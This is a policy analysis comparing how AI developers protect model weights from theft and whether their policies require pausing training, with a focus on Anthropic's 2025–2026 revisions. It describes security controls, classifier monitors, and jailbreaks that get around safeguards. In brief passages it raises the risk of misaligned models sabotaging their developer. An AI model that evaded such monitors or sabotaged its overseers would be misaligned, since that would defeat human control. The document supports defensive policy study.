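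Google DeepMind's security recommendation for models that could assist cyberattacks is the hardest to defend. The company expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm from a stolen model. That is plausible for flaws that a software company can fix in a few days, but much less plausible for weaknesses like those that unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found in the internet's cryptography, which will take organisations months or years to deal with. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want such a model, but SL2+, the level it recommends, isn't meant to stop them.

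For fully automated AI research, it recommends SL4, although this could slow its own work considerably. A state that made stealing the model a top priority could still succeed at SL4, and a model able to replace a whole research team might justify the effort.

#### Whether the levels bind training

Google DeepMind applies its security test to "further development" as well as to release. For example, a model that could help with biological weapons needs adequate security for its weights during development, even if its safeguards against misuse by customers are unfinished. This is close in form to the principle that a developer should not train models beyond what it can secure.

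However, the company can pass in several ways. It can apply the recommended level of security, conclude that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, or decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it equals or exceeds the security that other developers give to similar models. This comparison with other developers weakens the rule most, because if every developer used it, they could all keep training behind equally poor security. The policy also has no explicit instruction to stop training if a model fails the test, although that seems to follow, because Google DeepMind would have judged the risk of further development unacceptable.

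Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before its first release to outsiders and runs smaller checks after later rounds of training. It tries to leave a margin by setting "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level. But it may choose the specific protections only once a model has reached the dangerous level, when the weights already exist, so securing them could be delayed further.

#### Why it wants other developers to do the same

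Google DeepMind says its recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". This reasoning is sound when several developers have equally capable models, because a thief can target the developer with the weakest security. It is less convincing for a developer that is ahead of the others. If Google DeepMind were the only company with a model that could automate AI research, whether anyone could steal such a model would depend only on its own security.

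AI Lab Watch agrees that the strongest security needs coordination, because a company that adopted SL5 alone would slow itself down. It suggests that companies publish the security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and announce when they fall short of it. Google DeepMind does something like the former by recommending security levels for the whole field, but it doesn't commit to announcing when its own security is lower. It would aim to share relevant information with the authorities if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public.

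### Meta

Meta wrote its original Frontier AI Framework to fulfil a commitment it made in May 2024. It replaced that framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new framework, Meta rates a model's risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. It looks for threats involving cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over the model.

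Meta classifies a model as high-risk if releasing it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Meta must reduce the risk of such a model to moderate or lower before releasing it, and protect the weights against theft and tampering. A model is critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. It is also critical if releasing it would enable a catastrophic attack that could not otherwise happen, and Meta can't reduce that risk under its planned release.

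Meta will continue developing a critical model only if it has finished assessing the risks and has already implemented and tested safeguards that reduce them to moderate or lower. Protecting a critical model would require very tight restrictions on access to its weights, which Meta considers "functionally incompatible with continued active development" because the wider team needs to work with the model.

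For chemical and biological weapons, Meta counts the ways a model could contribute to an attack before its full release, including through stolen weights. The boundary between high and critical therefore depends partly on Meta's own security. If a model could help terrorists and is likely enough to be stolen, it should count as critical even if Meta has no plans to release it.

At the high risk level, Meta promises stronger access controls and security to prevent theft of the model's weights. At the critical level, it promises stronger access controls only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so the more dangerous model gets the weaker promise, at least on paper. This is a serious weakness, although the requirement to reduce the risk before continuing may make up for it. A company that found proper security too expensive could still cite the exception.

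Meta is much more exact about how it tests models than about how hard their weights must be to steal. In cybersecurity, for example, it starts with simple hacking puzzles in several categories. If a model has at least a 75 per cent chance of solving the puzzles in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and gives it harder, more realistic tests. Meta has no comparable measure for weight security, and it does not use RAND's levels or name a class of attacker that its security should stop. It does promise to publish an overview of its weight security with each major release, which could give outsiders more detail.

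Meta also releases some models' weights for anyone to download, after which theft of those weights no longer matters. Before releasing a model this way, Meta tests what people could do with it if they trained it further, as a thief could with a stolen copy.

### Help with biological weapons under four policies

The comparison below covers help with biological weapons, the danger that all four companies address most directly. Anthropic's entry gives the threshold and security standard from its 2025 policy and its February 2026 withdrawal of the promise to pause.

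| Developer | What the model can do | Security for the weights | If that security is missing during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat | High controls, with no class of attacker named | No stated duty to stop |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat without human intervention | Not specified in the 2025 framework | Halt development |
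| Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources, adding to the expected harm on a severe scale | SL2+ recommended | Development can continue if the company judges its security adequate |
| Meta, high | Contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack if released | Stronger access controls and other protections, with no class of attacker named | No stated duty to stop |
| Meta, critical | Contribute substantially to a catastrophic attack even before release, including through theft | Stronger access controls, as far as feasible and commercially practicable | Stop unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
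| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons | ASL-3, roughly RAND's SL3 | No promise to stop since February 2026 |

The companies largely agree on when extra security becomes necessary. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all start at about the point where a model could help non-experts. They differ more on how strong that security should be. Of the standards that can be placed on RAND's scale, Anthropic's is the most demanding, but its policy no longer includes the original penalty for falling short. OpenAI and Meta keep a duty to stop, but only for models considerably more dangerous than those that first require better security.

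AI Lab Watch notes that none of the policies guarantees a company will have the right security ready when its model crosses a threshold.

### Companies without a firm rule and the Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind has no firm rule that training must stop if security is missing, and Anthropic has had none since February 2026. Governments had encouraged companies to go further. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections for each, and be prepared to pause development or release if those protections are not in place.

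At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made the stronger promise not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. Meta signed these commitments that month. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and said it still intended to fulfil them.

In principle, the Seoul promise covers a model that is too dangerous to train because the developer can't protect its weights. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. A company that judges its risks by comparison with other developers, as Google DeepMind allows itself to do, could keep the promise even if its weights were easy to steal.

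## How Anthropic met its own security standard in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its policy required better protection for the model's weights than for those of any earlier Claude model. This appears to be the first time a developer's policy called for stronger weight security for a model the developer had already trained. Anthropic said it had met the standard, ASL-3, partly by adding more than 100 security controls. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

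### What Anthropic could not rule out

The relevant threshold, the lower of Anthropic's two for weapons, concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic compares what such people could do with full access to the model to what they could have done with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. The fixed date matters because a model only slightly more helpful than its predecessor could still be far more helpful than anything available in 2023.

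According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for ASL-3 protections that it didn't need them, but it had improved on some tests related to making biological weapons. Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold, so it began preparing the protections for its next leading model before it knew whether that model would need them.

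Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tests, including tests about acquiring viruses. It also behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved less, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported the interview in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025).

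None of this established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic called the new protections precautionary and said it might remove them if further testing showed they weren't needed. But its policy required them unless it could show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, and it could not. This rule worked well here because testing a model near a threshold takes a long time, and without the rule Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under the old protections while still testing it.

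The experts Anthropic consulted thought that AI would mostly help weapon-makers with long processes that require repeated conversations, rather than by supplying single facts. Anthropic added separate AI models that monitor customers' conversations with Opus 4 and block this kind of help with biological weapons. Weight security matters for this danger because someone who stole the weights could run Opus 4 without those monitors for as long as they liked.

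### The new security controls

Anthropic planned for attackers who might take over an employee's laptop, tamper with software the company relies on, break into an office or attack its cloud servers. It also considered how they might then gain wider access and copy the weights out. Most of the controls it chose were already common at security-conscious companies.

One of Anthropic's security measures was two-person authorisation for access to model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to reach the weights. Anthropic also allowed only approved software to run on staff computers, and required extra reviews and cryptographic signatures for some changes to sensitive code.

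The most unusual control was a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Such a limit slows theft and can also expose it, because copying the weights causes unusual traffic. RAND calls for a physical cap of this kind only from SL4 upwards, so Anthropic had started early on a measure usually meant to stop stronger attackers. However, its limits were "preliminary", and it expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. Anthropic did not publish the current rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Setting the limits immediately helped Anthropic detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

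Some of this work was well under way before Opus 4. When Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, it said many of the measures were already in place. The plans included decoys, such as fake model weights, to reveal intruders.

In its standard, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and it reported 5.2 per cent. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic's report doesn't include their findings. Anthropic itself decided that the controls were good enough. It acknowledged that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect, and that it still had to reduce exceptions and ways around the controls.

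### The amendment of 14 May

Version 2.1 of the policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, listed employees among the people ASL-3 security should stop. In a footnote, Anthropic promised to deal with "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In a footnote to version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, Anthropic promised to deal only with "basic insider risk" and excluded all insiders who were sophisticated or state-compromised. On 22 May, Anthropic announced that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

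The new footnote defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access, not their skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have continuing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. A skilled hacker in the accounts department could therefore be a basic insider.

| Employee who might steal the weights | Version 2.1, from 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, from 14 May 2025 |
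|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process the weights and can't request it | Covered | Covered |
| Has such access or can request it, and isn't working for a state | Covered by the promise to deal with most insider risk | Excluded |
| Is working for a state but isn't highly sophisticated | Unclear | Excluded |
| Is highly sophisticated and working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |

The third case was unclear because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, including by compromising an insider. The amendment therefore changed little about insiders working for states. It mainly excluded employees with access who might steal the weights for money, out of conviction or for a criminal group. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an employee with access, so Anthropic's standard was now weaker than SL3 on this point.

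### Whether the change was minor

Anthropic called the amendment a "minor revision" in its public log of changes and gave its reasons on the last page of the new policy. For weapons, it was mainly concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It thought few employees could steal the weights, and that those who could did not significantly affect the risk. For models that could automate a junior AI researcher's work, it was mainly worried about the model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

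These reasons are not convincing enough to make the change minor. The number of potential thieves affects how likely a theft is, but a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic's point about jailbreaks applies to any thief, so it is also an argument against requiring strong weight security for this threshold at all. The argument about AI research is weaker still. ASL-3 security is the only part of ASL-3 that the policy requires at that threshold, so it is odd to weaken it because theft isn't the main concern. The same standard would also have to protect much more capable models, up to the threshold for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

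Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, called the exception dubious. He thought it probably covered many employees, and that a company vulnerable to many of its employees is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because outsiders can hack an employee. For example, ASL-3 security is still meant to stop criminal gangs, but a gang that takes over the computer of a researcher with access to the weights can do much of what that researcher could do. If Anthropic's controls would not stop the researcher, they may not stop the gang.

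Two-person authorisation and restrictions on software should still work better against such a gang than against an employee. An employee can invent a plausible reason for a request and persuade a colleague to approve it more easily than a stranger who has taken over the employee's account can. The size of the difference depends on details that Anthropic has not published, including how many people have access.

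Stein-Perlman also objected to the timing. He presumed that Anthropic changed the standard at the last minute because it had to meet it and could not meet the old version. There is some indirect evidence for this, but no direct evidence. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's announcement accompanying the launch, listed defences against more sophisticated insiders among the things the company would continue to improve. A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic had to decide what "most insider risk" meant once it needed to show that it had met the standard. That would explain why it wrote a definition in May, but not why it chose one that excluded everyone with access.

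If Stein-Perlman is right, Anthropic may briefly have broken its own policy. It had to have ASL-3 security once it decided it couldn't rule out the danger, and its report on the launch doesn't give the date of that decision. If it decided before 14 May and could not meet the old standard, it needed temporary measures just as strong. It may have had them, or it may have decided after the amendment.

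Anthropic had dropped another promise shortly before it came due. In 2023 it had said it would define ASL-4, including early-warning tests, before training an ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it withdrew this promise, explaining that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. When Lovely asked about it, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, pointing to its formal process for approving changes. Lovely replied in effect that Anthropic had designed this process itself, and that breaking the policy carried no penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

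### Staff at the cloud companies

The meaning of "insider" was still in dispute six months later. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka pointed out, in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres. He argued that an executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights from its machines, and that a competent team with unlimited physical access would probably succeed. ASL-3 security is supposed to stop corporate espionage teams, so Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. He thought such a theft unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

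Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud. Habryka later reported that Clinton had also told him the May amendment dealt with his concerns. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies and now worked at Anthropic, likewise said the amendment put this kind of theft outside the standard. He thought ASL-3 security mainly needed to keep the weights from individual terrorists and small groups.

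Habryka objected that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic took "insider" to include another company's staff. If it did include them, he estimated, the exception would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with such authorisation, although the footnote refers to access to the systems that process the weights. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way.

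The two readings lead to very different standards. If only authorised access counts, Anthropic must still be able to stop most data-centre staff, and Habryka's objection stands unless the cloud companies' security would stop them. Another participant argued that it would, because even Amazon's most senior staff have no way to reach customers' data, and outside testers had found no gaps in Amazon's system. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of getting past such protections. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was well protected against people who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, though he did not know all the details. He said he would push for a clearer definition in the next version of the policy.

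### More security, but no known delay to training

The policy prompted a concerted effort across Anthropic to reach ASL-3 security, with a particular focus on limiting outgoing data, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026. He considered its effect on security a mixture of success and failure. The protections outlasted the promise to pause. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 policy still commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

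There is no public evidence that Anthropic delayed training because of ASL-3. Its report on the launch mentions no delay to Opus 4 or a later model, and doesn't specify which controls were in place when the weights of Opus 4 first existed. The weights were already worth stealing before release, because Anthropic and outside testers had to examine the finished model first. Anthropic's early preparation brought it closer to the principle that security should come before training, but there isn't enough public information to establish whether it met that principle.

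Anthropic's policy required a pause in training only if the security of its model weights fell short, so unfinished safeguards against misuse by customers would not have stopped training. By declaring that it met the security standard, Anthropic removed the need for a pause. If it could not have met the version in force until 13 May, it might have had to pause training without the amendment, which would have been the first real test of its promise to do so.

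## Why Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training if security fell behind. Nine months earlier, it had announced that it had met its ASL-3 security standard. The new version keeps the protections the company already had. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger security that might stop state attackers, but it does not promise to do so alone.

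### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does not include that sentence or a general rule for pausing. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause.

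The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training without adequate security | Ruled out, unless a competitor's conduct triggered the escape clause | No general promise, but Anthropic will delay in two situations |
| Weapons, lower threshold | ASL-3 security | ASL-3 protections or better, for chemical and biological weapons only |
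| Weapons, upper threshold | Probably ASL-4 security | At least ASL-3 protections, with security around RAND's SL4 recommended to the industry |
| AI research, lower threshold | ASL-3 security, and an argument that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals | Threshold removed |
| AI research, upper threshold | At least ASL-4 security | Security research and closer internal monitoring, with security around SL4 recommended to the industry |

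The last row is the most relevant to theft. Anthropic had promised to protect these models against theft by states, but now writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

ASL-3 protections remain a firm commitment, but the policy describes them more vaguely. Version 2.2 listed the kinds of attacker that ASL-3 security should stop. Version 3.0 drops that list and mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls", which Anthropic promises to keep at least as robust. Without the list, the policy also lacks the clearer definition of "insider" that Karnofsky wanted. It does recommend that developers with models past the AI research threshold guard against malicious employees, including the chief executive.

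Williams and Freund note that the starting point has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding requirements and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it begins with modest requirements and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated public goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models pose the same risk. If its case for continuing depends heavily on the comparison with competitors, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

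Risk Reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement. This is an improvement, since weight security matters for unreleased models too.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy lists the two situations in which Anthropic will delay training. Both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold.

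- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and will delay development until it does or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, and delay development until it can.

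Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but it won't necessarily delay in order to do so.

The promise about a clear lead is close to the principle that security should come before training. It can apply before the model exists, and Anthropic recommends that the argument for safety cover stolen weights.

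However, neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, where a competitor is about level with Anthropic and has poor or unknown security. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic can also continue when it is uncertain, because it has to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. A model that is dangerous for another reason, such as being able to find flaws in the internet's cryptography, doesn't trigger either promise unless it also passes the AI research threshold.

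After readers found the policy unclear, Anthropic added a passage to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April. The passage says that the company may refrain from training in other circumstances and "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic said this had been true all along. The passage creates no new duty, but it corrects the impression that Anthropic had ruled out pausing on its own. Anthropic delayed a training run that November.

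### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic released three more versions by July. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the upper weapons threshold to cover models that could replace the few specialists able to design new weapons. The changes to the AI research threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4 matter more here because that threshold determines when Appendix A applies.

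Version 3.0 kept the old measure, two years of AI progress in one year. Version 3.1 replaced it with two tests, and meeting either one is enough to reach the threshold. The first is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth.

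Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, made the second test harder to meet. Under version 3.1, AI tools could count as doubling the pace of progress even if they only kept it at its old level when it would otherwise have fallen by half. Version 3.4 excludes that case because it also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research.

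Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and steady progress doesn't qualify. Acceleration is a sensible warning sign of AI improving itself, but it is a poor measure of what a thief would gain. A model that doubles the productivity of a rival country's laboratories is worth stealing whether or not Anthropic's own progress is accelerating.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused to improve its protections while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could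 slow down alone unless regulators were involved.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was not rewriting the policy to avoid a pause that was already due. The argument largely depends on how competitors would respond to a pause, but neither the policy nor the announcement offers evidence of this.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons:

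- **Unclear tests.** Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and evidence like this was too weak to do so.
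- **Politics.** Governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety, and safety proposals had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
- **Cost and feasibility.** Anthropic had managed ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but thought the requirements at higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible".

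The quotation from RAND supports the rewrite less than it seems to, because RAND was writing in 2024 about SL5, and the security that Anthropic moved from its obligations to its recommendations is around SL4. Anthropic doesn't say what SL4 would cost or how long it would take. Karnofsky stressed how much effort even ASL-3 had required, which is some reason to expect SL4 to be very expensive. But a company can still promise not to train certain models without security that is very expensive.

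Karnofsky's own position goes further than the official one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's April 2026 post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky doesn't think being unable to prevent the theft of its weights is a reason for Anthropic to slow down, even if a model has passed the upper AI research threshold. He therefore directly rejects the principle in the case where theft would matter most. He argues that companies don't know enough to choose binding commitments wisely years in advance. He also thinks things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power, and he has written down the circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause.

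### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could commit Anthropic to very costly security or a pause. As Williams and Freund explain, this gave the company a reason not to declare thresholds crossed, which could mislead the public about the danger. Anthropic also used this to justify rewriting the policy.

The problem is worse when tests are unclear, because people can honestly reach the convenient answer. Anthropic had prepared the protections for Claude Opus 4 in advance, so it could be cautious. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower AI research threshold. It admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

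Crossing the lower threshold would not have required a pause, since Anthropic already had ASL-3 security. The upper threshold would have required ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had never fully defined, so the temptation to conclude that a model had not crossed it would have been much stronger. There is no public evidence that Anthropic misjudged a model for this reason.

Dropping the penalty makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest about a dangerous model, but it also removes a strong reason to build the security in time. Another solution would be to let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says that outside bodies should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Until then, Anthropic still has some incentive not to declare the AI research threshold crossed, because doing so can oblige it to delay.

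### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively. They thought that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the promise, and that a Risk Report in which it admitted to high risk would never attract as much attention as a pause. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

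They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added. They preferred an open withdrawal to either, and valued the roadmap and the reports on internal models. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that it should push harder for regulation if it believes companies can't solve the problem alone.

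Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the policy later, but he thought Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and made it harder to trust any AI company's commitments. He noted that the old escape clause had depended on a competitor's conduct, whereas Anthropic was now willing to cross thresholds first.

Karnofsky replied to this kind of criticism in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

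Anthropic's employees had encouraged that belief. One of them, Evan Hubinger, was the defender who pointed to the promise in bold type in 2023. He also said that the security conditions could trigger a pause on their own. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he maintained that he had meant only that it drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Oliver Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some told him that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

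Habryka's conversations were private, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, largely confirmed his account of the general impression. Thomas wrote that in 2023 and 2024 many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism. He still considered version 3.0 an improvement. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to withdraw it, but he wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise.

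Habryka's view seems right. A company that tells critics and recruits that it will stop, and later says that it won't, has broken a promise in the ordinary sense. This is true even though the policy always allowed the board to change it and Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to keep it.

Chris Painter of METR raised the more practical concern that, without a fixed threshold, danger might increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

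### Security goals since the rewrite

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, lists two main goals for protecting the company's models from theft and tampering (Anthropic, 2026). By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. By 1 July 2027, it wants to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, which has included the physical security of data centres since October.

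The second date may be too late, because Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the models could exist for months before Anthropic finishes the work meant to protect them.

A third goal concerned security against the best-resourced attackers. In February Anthropic listed possible research projects, including one that would keep staff from accessing raw weights by letting them use models only through a software interface. By April it had chosen two other projects, and it records their progress in *Previous goals* (2026).

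One project was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical protection. Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to work on the wider list of improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It also said in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive. The draft SL5 standard depends on such networks, so if they aren't ready in time, it will be much harder to protect powerful models against the most capable states.

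By October Anthropic was somewhat more optimistic. It had built prototypes to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, had begun introducing some of the controls, and planned to run finished models in isolated environments soon. It judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, although it had not focused on physical security. An outside assessor might have said the goal was partly met.

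The other project produced a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This helps detect tampering but does not stop a thief from copying the weights.

The Risk Reports have been more revealing than some critics expected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report disclosed a security incident that Anthropic contained within 90 minutes of learning of it, and in which nobody took model weights. The report also disclosed that the bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million contractor chats. Anthropic took eleven months to notice, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Those filters are part of the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its competitors do, so even its firmest remaining commitment depends on the company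 noticing when it falls short.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it could have withheld.

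Outside review has so far been narrower. METR examined the February report's section on automated research and had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it wanted better staff surveys and earlier indicators of progress (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). The best outside estimate of Anthropic's weight security is still SL3 or slightly below, at least one level short of what the company recommends for models that dramatically speed up AI research.

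## Models that were trained and then held back from release

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after withdrawing its promise to stop training, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Developers had held back finished models before, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and have done so since. No developer is known to have held back a model because its weights needed better protection.

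### Why Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview

The model showed signs early in training that it would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first such review of any model, to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, the day the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect.

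In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it, so Anthropic decided to give defenders a head start.

Anthropic's policy did not require it to hold the model back. The company wrote in a footnote to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that the decision did not stem from the policy. According to ai.rud.is, hacking isn't one of the four dangers the policy covers, so the policy set no threshold for it. Anthropic also concluded that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It therefore showed more restraint than it had promised, but it had no rule for when to end that restraint or how secure the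 weights should be in the meantime.

Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". But Altman runs a competitor, and the flaws the model found are good evidence that its ability was real. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

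### Who received it

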